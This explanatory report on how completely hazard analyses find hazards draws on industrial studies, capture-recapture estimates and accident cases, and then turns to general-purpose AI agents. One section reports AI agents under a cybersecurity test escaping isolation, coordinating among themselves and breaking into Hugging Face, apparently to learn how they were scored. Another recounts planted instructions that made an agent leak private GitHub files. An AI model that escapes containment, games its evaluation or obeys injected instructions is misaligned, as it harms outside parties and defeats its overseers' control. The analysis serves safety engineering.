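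| Type of factor | Share the methods would have identified |
|---|---|
| Physical | 66% |
| Human | 49% |
| Management and information | 33% |
| All factors | 55% |

The hardest factors to identify were maintenance errors, design errors and wrong diagnoses of the process's state. The methods often covered management problems in general terms without identifying the specific problem behind the incident. For example, an analysis might include "poor communication" but not the fact that the night shift never received the new procedure.

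Suokas and Pyy judged what the methods would have found instead of running the analyses and counting the results, and they already knew what had happened. Someone who knows that a mechanic connected a pipe to the wrong tank can easily believe that a HAZOP team would have thought of it. If hindsight affected Suokas and Pyy's judgements this way, the true figures are lower than 55%.

More recent reviews have reached similar figures. Park, Pasman and Rogers (2018), in *Does a HAZOP reveal to us all the hazards*, report that several studies checked after incidents whether earlier analyses had predicted them. The studies commonly found that analysts had identified only half of the important scenarios.

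Such reviews can make an analysis look worse than it was, because engineers install safeguards against the hazards they identify. Suppose a plant has 100 dangerous scenarios. Engineers identify 90 and reduce each one's chance of causing an accident to 1%. The other ten have no safeguards, and each has a 10% chance of causing an accident. On average, the identified scenarios cause $90 \times 0.01 = 0.9$ accidents and the missed ones cause $10 \times 0.1 = 1$. Someone who studied only the accidents would conclude that the engineers had identified just under half of the scenarios, although they had identified 90%. This bias would be smaller in the Finnish study if the plants had not already used the four methods.

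### Estimating the hazards that nobody found

Biologists use a technique called capture-recapture to estimate the size of an animal population without counting every animal. They catch some animals, tag and release them, then catch a second sample. If half the animals in the second sample have tags, the first catch was probably about half the population.

Caseley and colleagues applied it to hazards. Two companies were competing to supply the British Ministry of Defence with equipment for a land vehicle. Their safety teams worked separately from the same user requirements and under the same safety standard. An independent auditor compared their lists of hazards halfway through the competition. A second auditor, who had not seen the first auditor's results, compared them again at the end.

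Let $N$ be the unknown total, $N_1$ and $N_2$ the numbers that the two teams found, and $N_{12}$ the number they have in common. If the teams work independently and all hazards are equally easy to find, the first team should find the same share of the second team's hazards as of all hazards:

$$\frac{N_{12}}{N_2} = \frac{N_1}{N} \quad\Rightarrow\quad N = \frac{N_1 N_2}{N_{12}}$$

Halfway through, one company had found 45 hazards and the other 33, including 22 that both had found, so the estimated total was $45 \times 33 / 22 = 67.5$. These figures exclude some optional features that the ministry later dropped.

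| | Halfway | End |
|---|---|---|
| Found by company 1 | 45 | 40 |
| Found by company 2 | 33 | 41 |
| Found by both | 22 | 35 |
| Distinct hazards found | 56 | 46 |
| Estimated total | 67.5 | 46.9 |
| Estimated number that neither found | 11.5 | 0.9 |
| Share found by company 1 | 67% | 85% |
| Share found by company 2 | 49% | 87.5% |

Both teams were experienced, and each spent about 350 hours on tasks related to finding hazards. Still, one did not list excessive vibration, and the other did not list inadequate ventilation. Differences between the two designs explained some of the gaps, and the ministry told the winning company about some hazards it might have missed.

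Caseley and colleagues suggest that the analyses improved between the two comparisons. This is plausible for company 2, which added eight hazards. But the number of distinct hazards fell from 56 to 46, and more thorough work would not normally reduce that number. The teams may have merged entries or removed some that no longer applied. The second auditor may also have been more willing to treat two descriptions as the same hazard.

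Deciding which hazards match takes judgement. One company wrote "exposure to excessive noise" and the other "high audible noise level". These look the same, but the second could also mean that noise reveals soldiers' position to an enemy. One company listed only "human error" where the other listed a stressful working environment, inadequate training and inadequate technical manuals. An auditor could count this as one match, three or none. If the second auditor had rejected five of the 35 matches, the estimated total would have been about 55, and the estimated number of hazards missed by both companies would have been four instead of one.

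### Why the estimate is often too low

Capture-recapture fails if some animals are easier to catch than others, because the same ones will turn up in both samples. Hazards have this problem too. In an example from Caseley and colleagues, one team finds 30 hazards and another finds 20, all of which are on the first team's list. The formula gives a total of 30, which would mean the first team had found them all. But perhaps the second team did a quick job and found only the obvious hazards, which the first team would be likely to find too.

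An invented case shows how large the error can be. Suppose a system has 100 hazards, 40 easy and 60 hard. Each team finds an easy hazard with a probability of 90% and a hard one with a probability of 10%. On average:

- Each team finds $40 \times 0.9 + 60 \times 0.1 = 42$ hazards.
- The teams have $40 \times 0.9^2 + 60 \times 0.1^2 = 33$ in common.
- Together they find $42 + 42 - 33 = 51$ distinct hazards.
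- The formula estimates a total of $42 \times 42 / 33 \approx 53$.

The teams missed 49 hazards, although the estimate suggests they missed only two or three. Their results look much like those of the two companies at the end of the competition, which found 40 and 41 hazards with 35 in common. Nobody can tell from such figures alone whether the lists are nearly complete or missing half the hazards.

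The error has a general form. If each team finds hazard $i$ with probability $p_i$, independently of the other team, the formula gives approximately

$$\hat{N} \approx \frac{\left(\sum_i p_i\right)^2}{\sum_i p_i^2} \le N$$

The two sides are equal only if every hazard is equally easy to find. The two companies' teams were also likely to miss similar kinds of hazards, because both used HAZOP, checklists and experience from similar projects.

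The estimate can be too high if the teams look for different things. For the collision-avoidance study, the formula gives $22 \times 19 / 11 = 38$ hazards, eight more than the two analysts found. (Beer's 21 hazards count as 19 here because some share an entry on Sulaman's list.) FMEA starts from components and STPA from commands, which would reduce the overlap and raise the estimate. Both analysts probably found the obvious hazards, which would lower it. It's impossible to say which effect was larger.

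Capture-recapture is therefore better for showing that analysts have missed hazards than for showing that they have found nearly all of them. If two competent teams analyse the same design and agree on only half of their hazards, each has probably missed many. Near-complete agreement is harder to interpret, because the teams may think alike and miss the same hazards.

### Disagreement about severity

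Analysts who identify the same hazard may still disagree about how bad it is. Caseley and colleagues compared the severity ratings for the 35 hazards that both companies had found by the end:

| Difference between the ratings | Hazards | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23 | 65.7% |
| One step | 7 | 20.0% |
| Two steps | 3 | 8.6% |
| Three steps | 2 | 5.7% |

A three-step difference means that one company rated a hazard negligible and the other rated it catastrophic. Most of the large differences had a reasonable explanation, such as one design using more toxic materials than the other. But someone found these explanations only by comparing the ratings.

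These disagreements matter because severity ratings often determine how much work engineers put into controlling a hazard, as in ISO 26262. A company can identify a hazard and still do too little about it if it rates the severity too low.

Raw counts are also misleading because some hazards matter more than others. A team that finds 39 of 40 hazards has done badly if the one it missed kills people. Suokas tried to allow for this by considering how many safety measures each analysis led to, and how many accidents and days of sick leave were at stake.

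### What the figures imply for AI

A hazard analysis of an AI agent may be incomplete even if competent people carried it out carefully. Experienced teams missed hazards in chemical plants and military equipment, although these had a known purpose and resembled earlier systems. AI developers could have a second team repeat the analysis without seeing the first list, to check for hazards the first team missed.

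The Finnish results are a particular concern for general-purpose AI, because the older methods did worst on management and information. Carlucci and colleagues found many of the weaknesses around an AI coding agent in this area, such as duties with no named owner and reviews that become less strict over time. STPA covers management explicitly and may do better, but Suokas and Pyy published their study long before STPA existed, so they could not test it.

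An analyst can't conclude from these percentages that a list of AI hazards is 55% or 85% complete, because the figures depend on the system, the people doing the analysis and how completeness was measured. Hazard analysis might find a smaller share of the hazards in AI, since users keep finding new tasks for a model and analysts have less experience to draw on. In some respects it might do better, since developers can run a model thousands of times in a simulated environment, which isn't possible with a chemical plant.

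Capture-recapture also requires that both teams study the same system. If a developer updates the model or connects it to a new tool between the two analyses, the hazards change. A more serious problem is that people who analyse advanced AI often read the same documents and worry about the same catastrophes. Suppose two developers each list cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. The formula gives an estimated total of $3 \times 3 / 3 = 3$ hazards, which implies that neither developer missed any.

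None of the AI studies from 2025 and 2026 described so far measured what share of hazards an analysis found. Their closest measures were counts of the unsafe control actions that different language models listed, or of the violations of an existing requirement that a monitor caught.

Researchers could measure this for a particular AI agent with the methods that the nuclear and defence studies used. Two teams could analyse the same version of the agent separately, and an auditor could match their lists. In a second test, some teams could use STPA and others FMEA or ordinary red-teaming to analyse descriptions of agents as they were before a known incident. Some descriptions should be of agents with no known incident, so that the researchers can count false alarms. The analysts would have to be unfamiliar with the incidents, which rules out any language model that might have been trained on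 accounts of them.

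## What do accident records show about missed hazards?

In several well-documented accidents, engineers had identified the hazard but rated its risk too low, or wrote a constraint against it that was never implemented in the finished system. In others, they assumed the hazard could not occur or never thought of it. Investigators can often tell which happened because they can read a company's internal documents. Accident records are a poor guide to how well hazard analysis works in general, since nobody records the accidents it prevented.

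### Four ways to miss a hazard

A hazard can get past the people responsible for safety in four ways:

- Nobody lists it.
- Analysts list it but rate it too low.
- Analysts leave it out because of an assumption about how people will use the system or where it will operate.
- People know about it, but nobody enforces the constraint.

A longer search may reveal an unlisted hazard, but a constraint that the programmers never received needs a different remedy.

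The US Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency, has investigated serious accidents at chemical plants since 1998. Kaszniak (2010), in *Oversights and omissions in process hazard analyses*, used its findings to show how companies leave hazards "undetected or unappreciated" by skipping hazard analysis or doing it badly. Park (2017), in *Data-Based Semi-Automatic Hazard Identification for More Comprehensive Identification of Hazardous Scenarios*, reports Kaszniak's count. Of 46 board reports published between 1998 and 2008, 21 directly concerned hazard analysis:

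| What went wrong | Cases | Share of the 21 |
|---|---|---|
| The company had done no hazard analysis | 9 | 43% |
| The analysis ignored lessons from earlier incidents | 8 | 38% |
| The analysts judged the scenario not credible | 4 | 19% |

In 12 of the 21 cases, a company had analysed the process and still had the accident. In eight of those, the analysts should have recognised the hazard from past experience. Hazard analysis wasn't directly at issue in the other 25 reports, but that doesn't show that the analyses behind them were good.

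Baybutt (2003), in *On the Ability of Process Hazard Analysis to Identify Accidents*, suggests that teams may dismiss a scenario that later happens because people tend to reject scenarios they have never experienced, especially at a plant that has run well for years. Operators who have often seen a reactor get slightly too hot without harm may stop worrying about it, even though the reaction could eventually run away. Teams also struggle to identify accidents that require several events. If 50 things can go wrong at a plant, there are 1,225 possible pairs and 19,600 possible groups of three. HAZOP teams examine a plant one section at a time, which makes it harder to spot combinations of events in different sections.

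### Hazards that nobody listed

Mars Polar Lander had a serious software flaw besides the one that probably destroyed it. *Mars Polar Lander/Deep Space 2 Loss*, the report of a review board at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, explains that the lander was supposed to switch to a backup receiver if it went too long without a command from Earth. After landing, however, the software would start timing the wait only once it had received a command. If the main receiver had broken during the descent, the lander could not have received that command, so it would never have switched to the backup.

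A second error would have prevented the switch anyway. Engineers had set the waiting time to 24 hours, but the timer restarted whenever the lander woke from sleep, and the lander never stayed awake that long.

Reviewers missed both errors. Testers missed them too, because they always sent commands after the simulated landing and so never tested a receiver that had failed during descent. Engineers found the errors only after the lander was lost, when they used a fault tree to look for possible causes. The flaw might not have been fatal, because in some cases a separate program would have switched receivers a few days later.

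The missing constraint was that the lander must switch to its backup receiver within a stated time if it has received no command since landing. STPA might have led analysts to this constraint, because it requires them to ask when not giving a command, such as "switch receivers", would be dangerous.

The 2023 accident in which a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco is harder to classify. According to Koopman and Widen, the company tried to present it as a freak event nobody could have foreseen. The chain of two collisions was unusual, but a car moving while a person is underneath it is a hazard regardless of how the person got there.

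Cruise's recall notice that November described software that could make a car pull over after a crash when it should have stayed in place. This suggests Cruise's engineers had considered both responses. Cruise does not appear to have published the hazard analysis behind that design, so outsiders can't tell whether it included a trapped pedestrian. Koopman and Widen report that the robotaxi stopped and then lost track of the pedestrian. Under the constraint that a car must not move until it has located any injured person, it should stay in place if it loses track of someone.

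### A hazard rated too low

Boeing had listed the hazard behind two crashes of its 737 MAX that killed 346 people. The aircraft's new engines tended to push its nose up in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS that adjusted the tail to push the nose down. MCAS acted when a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. In both crashes, the left sensor gave a false reading. It read about 20 degrees higher than the right sensor on a Lion Air flight in October 2018, and 59 degrees higher on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. On the Lion Air flight, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes.

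The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) reports that Boeing had identified "uncommanded MCAS" activation as a hazard in its analysis, including the case in which MCAS moved the tail as far as it could. Boeing rated the hazard "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". The rating relied on the assumption that pilots would notice the problem easily, counteract it immediately without exceptional skill, and follow a memorised procedure if it continued.

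Boeing tested the hazard with pilots in a simulator by moving the tail directly instead of simulating a faulty sensor. In the air, the faulty sensor also made the captain's control column shake and triggered warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Neither the simulator tests nor the written analysis covered how pilots would respond to all of this at once.

The NTSB compared the two accident flights with the previous flight of the Lion Air aircraft, which had the same fault. The three crews responded differently, and none responded as Boeing had assumed. The crew on the earlier flight eventually switched off the automatic adjustment and landed safely. So pilots could control the hazard, but Boeing couldn't count on every crew to do so in time.

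Boeing also had evidence against its own rating and didn't act on it. A House Transportation Committee report (2020) describes a simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to the fault and called the condition "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume a response within four seconds. According to CBS News, the test data date from 2012 and the result appeared in six internal reports, but Boeing never told its regulator or the airlines.

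Two constraints would have applied to MCAS. It must not push the nose down because of one false sensor reading. If it does, pilots must be able to recognise and stop it in time, despite all the other alerts that the same fault causes. The NTSB recommended something close to the second constraint, that manufacturers consider all the alerts that could accompany a failure before assuming that pilots will respond correctly. The first constraint is stronger because it doesn't depend on the pilots.

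### An assumption about where people cross

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The road was dry and lit by street lamps, according to NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*. The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, Smart Cities Dive reports, but the software kept reclassifying her and so could not predict where she was going.

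Rappler quotes the NTSB as saying that "the system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". Herzberg was crossing away from a crosswalk, and the software never settled on treating her as a person who might walk into the car's path. It detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact, and even then it suppressed hard braking.

It isn't clear that Uber did any hazard analysis that could have been distorted by the assumption that pedestrians use crossings. The Uber unit running the tests had no formal safety plan and no separate safety division, according to Fortune (2019). Someone may have considered pedestrians outside crossings and dismissed the hazard, or nobody may have thought of it. Either way, the design worked only if people crossed at designated crossings.

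It also relied on the safety driver to watch the road. The driver was watching a video on a mobile device. Less than five months earlier, Uber had reduced the number of safety drivers in each car to one.

One safety constraint would have required the car to keep a safe distance from any person or object in its path, regardless of where that person or object was or how the software classified it. With more than five seconds' warning, a car that slowed down for any unexplained object ahead would probably have had time to stop. Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Uber had an interest in saying this, but the claim is consistent with how early the sensors detected her. A second constraint would have required Uber to have an attentive person supervising every test car on a public road.

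### A requirement that never reached the programmers

Engineers had written a constraint that would probably have saved Mars Polar Lander from the false touchdown signal. Their system requirements stated that the lander must not use data from the leg sensors until it was 12 metres above the surface, later changed to 40 metres. When engineers copied the requirements into the software specification, they left out that sentence. They also hadn't explained in the original that the constraint was meant to guard against false signals, so nothing alerted the programmers to the danger.

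JPL sets out how the software then failed. It read each sensor every 10 milliseconds and recorded a touchdown after two positive readings in a row. A false signal of 20 milliseconds or more would therefore always count as a touchdown, and one shorter than 10 milliseconds never would. For a signal lasting $T$ milliseconds, with $T$ between 10 and 20, the result depended on when the readings happened to fall:

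$$P(\text{false touchdown}) = \frac{T - 10}{10}$$

A 15-millisecond signal had a 50% chance of registering. After the loss, engineers twice tested the legs of a similar lander in Mars-like cold, and both times at least one leg gave a false signal longer than 20 milliseconds.

At 40 metres, the software checked whether any sensor was stuck in the "touchdown" position. The false signal had ended about a minute earlier, so the sensor passed. But the software had kept its record of a touchdown, so it shut down the engines. One extra line of code, resetting the record before each reading, would have prevented this, and engineers added it to the next lander. The first lander sent no data during its descent, so nobody can be certain of the cause, but the board had little doubt about it.

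The project missed several chances to catch the error:

- A test of the legs on 16 June 1997 showed the false signal. Two weeks later, reviewers went through the code without the engineer responsible for the sensors, and the signal did not come up.
- In June 1998, engineers unfolded the legs with the flight software running, but someone had wired the sensors incorrectly and no signal got through. They fixed the wiring and did not repeat the test.
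- After NASA lost another Mars probe in September 1999, more than 50 experts drew up a fault tree for the lander's descent. JPL reports that this tree included a premature touchdown signal. The team dropped its concern after the contractor, Lockheed Martin, described how it had designed and tested the software.

The hazard was therefore on a list before the landing. A more complete list would not have helped, but testing the original requirement would have. The board also blames the working conditions. NASA wanted the lander for about half the cost of its predecessor, many of the contractor's staff worked 60 hours a week, and often only one person was responsible for a key technical area.

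Similar cases appear in the chemical industry. Baybutt points out that after a team identifies a scenario, it still has to recommend a remedy, managers have to agree, and someone has to do the work. According to ISHN, Williams did not effectively carry out a hazard-analysis recommendation to protect a reboiler at one of its plants. The reboiler later ruptured, causing a fatal explosion. At a DuPont plant in West Virginia, workers were supposed to replace a hose carrying the toxic gas phosgene at least once a month. The Chemical Safety Board (CSB) found that the hose had been in service for seven months when it burst and killed a worker.

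### Harm without a crash

Analysts can also miss a hazard because their definition of harm doesn't include it. Several of the robotaxi incidents that Koopman and Widen collected involved no crash and no injury, so engineers who consider only collisions would have had no reason to look for them:

| Incident | Who bears the loss | Possible constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Robotaxis block emergency crews | People waiting for help, and crews who must deal with the car | Leave the travel lanes when a fire engine with its siren on is nearby |
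| Many robotaxis get stranded in one place | Everyone who needs the street | Avoid a road where another robotaxi is already stuck |
| Robotaxis drag power lines and barrier tape, or drive into wet concrete | Repair crews, passers-by and the city | Do not enter a closed road |
| Robotaxis attract passengers away from buses and trains | Travellers in general, because cars are more dangerous than public transport | None that a single car could follow |

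Koopman and Widen propose the first two constraints, and the third follows from the incidents they describe. No engineer working on the car can control the fourth loss, so a city or regulator would have to deal with it.

The 74 cases reported by San Francisco's fire department delayed crews, but nobody has proved that any of them harmed a person. Eleven occurred in or near the Tenderloin, a small, poor district with an unusually high number of emergency calls. An engineer who rated each case separately might call them all minor and not notice who bore the risk.

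Accident records can reveal a hazard through a pattern across crashes. Koopman and Widen describe a driving-assistance system involved in at least 14 collisions with emergency vehicles, which injured 15 people and killed one. Investigators had not tied the crashes to one reproducible defect, but the maker eventually issued a recall in response to the pattern.

### Recalls and investigations since 2025

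Some of these hazards recurred after Koopman and Widen described them in 2024. They had reported a mass stranding that the company attributed to an overloaded phone network, and asked what would happen if a disaster cut off communications or the power to traffic lights. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco left robotaxis from Waymo, the largest US operator, stuck at junctions with dead traffic lights. Waymo said its cars were designed to treat a dead light as a four-way stop, but sometimes sent remote staff a request for confirmation. It said so many requests arrived at once that replies were slow.

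Waymo had evidently planned for a dead traffic light, but it seems to have underestimated the risk of hundreds failing together, much as engineers can underestimate the risk from two sensors that share a power supply. A suitable constraint would have required the cars to be able to clear a junction safely without help from remote staff.

The same month, Waymo recalled its software because its robotaxis had driven past school buses that had stopped for children. The US road-safety regulator had opened an investigation in October, and the NTSB opened another in January 2026. This hazard was public knowledge, and traffic law already required vehicles to stop for these buses. Koopman and Widen's catalogue includes a case in which a vehicle with its driving automation switched on struck a child leaving a school bus.

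An earlier recall, in May 2025, covered about 1,200 Waymo cars that could hit chains, gates and similar barriers. This recall matches the published hazards less closely. Koopman and Widen warn that software may treat barrier tape as a harmless bit of plastic, which is a related but different problem. An analyst who had read that warning might or might not have thought of chains.

### The Hugging Face break-in

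In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found in its August 2026 investigation that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating with one another and that about 700 took part in the attack. The attack seemed to be aimed mainly at learning how the evaluation was scored.

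The relevant constraint is that agents under test must not be able to affect anything outside the test. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents, so it had presumably considered some version of this hazard. But there seems to be no public hazard analysis of the evaluation from before the break-in, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI had listed an attack on another company as a hazard but failed to enforce the constraint, had dismissed such an attack as too unlikely, or had not thought of it. Carlucci and colleagues' list for a coding agent includes the system under evaluation influencing its own tests. That is close to the agents' apparent motive, but it doesn't cover an attack on an outsider.

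### What accident records leave out

Hindsight makes missed hazards look more obvious than they were. Investigators know which document mattered, but the analysts had to find it among thousands of pages. Baybutt mentions a standard 46-page checklist and argues that no team could apply it to every part of a plant without becoming exhausted. Hindsight also weakens Suokas and Pyy's study of past incidents.

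An accident does not prove that analysts were wrong to call it unlikely. Suppose they correctly estimate that a scenario has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening at a plant in any year. If 5,000 plants have the same equipment, it will happen at one of them about once every two years, and investigators will then find a report that calls it very improbable. Similarly, if an AI agent runs millions of times a day, a failure with a one-in-a-million chance per run would happen daily.

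People also have reasons to exaggerate. A company facing a lawsuit benefits if an accident looks unforeseeable, and the people suing it benefit if it looks obvious. Baybutt's argument that criticism of hazard analysts is often unfair is reasonable, but Baybutt had a stake in it, having worked for a safety consultancy and written partly in response to lawyers who blamed analysts for accidents.

A more basic problem is that accidents prevented by hazard analysis leave no accident report. We can therefore use Kaszniak's 12 accidents at plants with a prior analysis to study how hazard analysis fails, but not to estimate how often. Baybutt notes that US companies had carried out many thousands of analyses since regulators made them compulsory for highly hazardous processes in 1992. Twelve accidents are few by comparison, but the Chemical Safety Board investigates only the more serious ones, and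 nobody knows how many accidents there would have been without the analyses.

Public records of AI incidents also seldom include the developer's earlier hazard analysis. The NTSB could read Boeing's safety analysis, and JPL's board could trace a missing sentence from one specification to the next, but collections such as the AI Incident Database rely mainly on news reports, which usually describe what a system did and whom it harmed. Without the hazard analysis, researchers can't sort incidents into the four kinds of miss or learn which is most common. Regulators could require developers to attach the relevant entry from their hazard list to each incident report, or to state that there was none.

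## Can the list of hazards for general-purpose AI be complete?

Analysts can prove that a hazard list for general-purpose AI is complete relative to a written model of the system. They can also argue, less conclusively, that it covers every way a particular loss could happen. But nobody can show that it includes every hazard in the world. Developers can still estimate how often unlisted hazards will turn up, and for some losses they can limit the damage without knowing its cause.

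### Three meanings of "complete"

A list is complete relative to a model if analysts have examined every command and context in the model. The calendar agent has three tools and STPA has four types of unsafe control action, so there are 12 entries to fill in, and anyone can check that none is blank. Thomas's context tables and the Alloy search for leaks are exhaustive in the same way. But if the user connects the agent to a messaging app, all 12 entries will still be filled in, and the analysis will no longer cover all of the agent's tools.

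A list is complete relative to a set of losses if it includes every hazard that could lead to one of them. Analysts can support a claim of completeness by dividing the possibilities into categories that together cover every case. For example, private data can reach Bob either through one of the agent's tools or by some other route. But the other route could be a log file, a shared screen or something nobody has thought of, so filling in that category depends on what the analysts know. They can also check whether the list covers every past leak, which can reveal a gap but can't prove that there are none. Even a complete list can omit hazards that lead only to losses outside the chosen set.

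A list is complete relative to the world if it includes every hazard that could cause an unacceptable loss in practice. No amount of evidence can establish that a list is complete in this sense, though a single accident from an unlisted hazard can disprove it. This is true even for a chemical plant with a fixed purpose. Primatech's *Completeness of Scenario Identification in PHA* (2018) points out that analysts of such plants depend on brainstorming and on subjective judgements about which events are credible. Their results are limited by the method and by the team's creativity, competence and resources.

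It's easy to mistake a hazard list that is complete relative to a model for one that is complete relative to the world. Ziosi and colleagues cite Koessler and Schuett's warning that taxonomies of AI risk can give a misleading sense of completeness when no data support them.

### Coverage and precision

Analysts could try to avoid gaps by writing very broad constraints, but these are hard to check:

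| Constraint | Can a program check it? | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The system must not cause serious harm | No | Almost nothing |
| Private data must not reach anyone without a right to see it | Only if someone has recorded who has that right, and the program can see every route | Every harm except disclosure |
| No outgoing email may contain data private to its recipient | Yes, if the labels on the data are correct | Disclosure through shared calendars, files and other tools |

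Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, looked for this problem in 80 benchmarks that test the security and safety of AI agents. Of these, 61% state no requirements and rely on the agent's common sense. Another 24% give only broad goals, such as refusing "anything unsafe", without defining what is unsafe. The remaining 15% state verifiable requirements, and each of these benchmarks is for an agent built for a single domain. For example, an airline agent must not help change a ticket once the passenger has flown part of the journey.

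For three benchmarks with verifiable requirements, Hong and colleagues found that ordinary code could enforce 74% of the requirements, nearly always with simple checks. When they left the same requirements to the model's judgement, it violated them in 20% to 78% of tasks, depending on the test. The code prevented these violations without reducing the number of tasks completed. This is good evidence for precise constraints, but the 74% is a share of the requirements somebody had written down, and it doesn't measure how many hazards those requirements cover.

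### Why general-purpose AI makes completeness harder

Engineers can limit their search for a braking system's hazards to its operational design domain, such as motorways in dry weather. A general-purpose agent has no such boundary. In an example from *Sapien* (2026), a user tells an agent to make a bank transfer described in an email to Alice, and the agent's developer has never seen that email.

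The tools also change. An agent with 20 tools has 380 ordered pairs of different tools it can use. A 21st tool adds 40 more pairs and 1,140 more sequences of three different tools. Most are harmless, but Doshi and colleagues describe a case in which an outsider planted instructions that made an agent read private files on the software platform GitHub and publish them in a public part of the site. Reading files and publishing code are both normal tasks for such an agent, so analysts who considered each tool separately could have approved both.

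Each company involved may also know only part of the system. Ziosi and colleagues note that one company may adapt another's model and build it into a third company's product. There is no standard way to list these dependencies or decide who is responsible for each connection.

The list can also miss hazards that come from the model's own behaviour. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, points out that designers determine how a model learns but not what it learns. They can't work out its behaviour from its design the way they could with a train-door controller.

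Finally, some people look for gaps on purpose. An attacker can try thousands of wordings to find one that gets past a safeguard, then share it with others, even if an ordinary user might never have found it.

Doshi and colleagues conclude that general-purpose agents are hard to secure because their wide scope makes it difficult to state precise safety requirements. They therefore study agents built for one task. The results of Hong and colleagues point to the same conclusion, but the two papers share three authors, so they aren't independent.

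These arguments rule out a list of every hazard that could arise in the world, but analysts can still complete a table for a particular version of an agent with a particular set of tools. That table covers less of what the agent might do than a similar table would for a train door, and it goes out of date as soon as someone adds a tool.

### Restricting the domain

Khlaaf proposes defining an operational design domain for each use of an AI system and assessing the risks of each use separately. Aviation authorities similarly approve a particular aircraft design against specific requirements rather than trying to certify vehicles in general. Khlaaf sees no reason to begin by evaluating a general-purpose model for every conceivable task.

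Under this proposal, analysts describe a domain in five categories:

- the application, such as health or law
- the people involved, including those whose data the system uses
- the points where harm could enter or leave the system, such as training data or an interface
- characteristics that the law protects, such as race or disability
- assets, such as money, data and equipment

Analysts must consider every category, even if they see no risk in it, and look for hazards that arise from combinations of categories. In one of Khlaaf's examples, the application is health, the people are patients, the entry point is training data and the protected characteristic is race. The hazard is that a skin-cancer classifier trained on too few images of darker skin may mistake a cancer for something harmless.

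This works well for an airline's booking agent. The airline can give it only the tools for looking up and changing tickets, so the agent can't leave its domain even if a user asks it to. The approach works less well for a personal assistant marketed as able to do almost anything. Khlaaf's sample list of applications has 17 areas, and "law" alone includes drafting a will and advising a prisoner. A company that assessed each use separately would have to either block the uses it had not assessed or accept that its list of hazards doesn't cover them.

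### Routes that many harms share

Analysts may not need to list every harm if many harms depend on the same step. The calendar agent can affect other people only by changing an event or sending an email. If engineers control both actions well, they also guard against harms that nobody listed. A network barrier that held would have stopped the Hugging Face break-in, even if nobody had foreseen an attack on another company.

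Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, provide tools for finding such steps. Probabilistic risk assessment is a method from the nuclear and space industries for tracing the sequences of events that lead to harm and estimating how likely they are. In the adapted version, assessors work forwards from what an AI system can do, and backwards from a harm to whatever it would require. They then estimate each step, for example:

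$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{capability}) \times P(\text{misuse} \mid \text{capability}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{misuse})$$

A safeguard that makes one step ten times less likely also makes every scenario that needs that step ten times less likely, including scenarios missing from the list. This assumes that nobody can retry until the safeguard fails or take another route. The safeguard also helps only if the route it guards is narrow. Engineers can examine every email a calendar agent sends, but an agent with a web browser and permission to run any program can reach almost anything, and it needs that access for its normal work.

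Wisakanto and colleagues consider it impossible to enumerate all the ways AI could cause harm, so they examine many kinds of hazard roughly rather than a few in depth. Assessors sample hazards from a classification of the system's capabilities, its specialised knowledge, its means of acting on the world, and the areas of life it could affect. They imagine each item at its highest plausible level while everything else stays the same, and ask what new harms would become possible. They also consider how pairs of items could combine, and look for harm from the system's successes as well as its mistakes. For example, a model that is good at planning but poor at foreseeing side effects could competently carry out a dangerous plan.

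The upper levels of the classification are meant to cover the whole field, but the individual hazards are only examples. Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that assessors may focus too much on these examples and overlook more unusual risks, and that the method can't fully deal with unknown ones. The summary report also gives the highest risk level in each group instead of a total, so a hundred moderate hazards could look no worse than one, although a separate table counts them.

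### Broad hazards, open searches and updates

Analysts can get both coverage and precision by writing a few broad hazards and refining each into constraints that a program can check. For example, the hazard "private data reach a person with no right to see them" covers tools that don't exist yet. When engineers give the AI a messaging app, they can ask how it could lead to that hazard and write a new constraint. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* says that links from constraints to hazards make such updates easier, because analysts can find which entries a change affects. The broad list may stay nearly complete for years, but the precise constraints will still have gaps.

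Testers can look for those gaps without a fixed list of dangers, for instance by giving an agent realistic tasks and recording anything harmful. Public incident databases can suggest further hazards, but Ziosi and colleagues warn that many rely on voluntary reports and tend to include the incidents that attract attention, which may not be the most common or most serious.

Developers can also keep revising the list after release. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend that developers decide in advance what will trigger a new assessment, such as a major update, a newly discovered attack or a sudden improvement in the model's ability to deceive, and name the person who must start it. Updating works well when a hazard causes minor incidents before serious ones, but it comes too late for the victims if the first incident is a disaster.

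### Two estimates of what remains unseen

Suppose testers sample 3,000 sessions at random from an agent's normal use and find no hazard that is missing from their list. If a new hazard appears in a share $p$ of sessions, the probability of seeing none in 3,000 is $(1-p)^{3000}$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ that makes this probability 5%:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/3000} \approx 0.001$$

This is the exact version of the rule used earlier for test cars, and *CORE-RL* (2026) uses a similar formula to decide how many trial runs a trained agent needs. The testers can be 95% confident that new hazards appear in no more than about 0.1% of sessions. If the agent handles a million sessions a day, new hazards could still appear in up to about 1,000 of them. To lower that bound to one a day, the testers would need to examine about three million sessions without finding a new hazard. If they recognise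 only half of the new hazards they see, every bound doubles.

The second estimate uses hazards that have already appeared. Suppose a developer has recorded 10,000 hazardous events and sorted them by type, and 40 types occurred exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next event will be of an unseen type is the number of types seen once divided by the number of events:

$$\frac{40}{10{,}000} = 0.4\%$$

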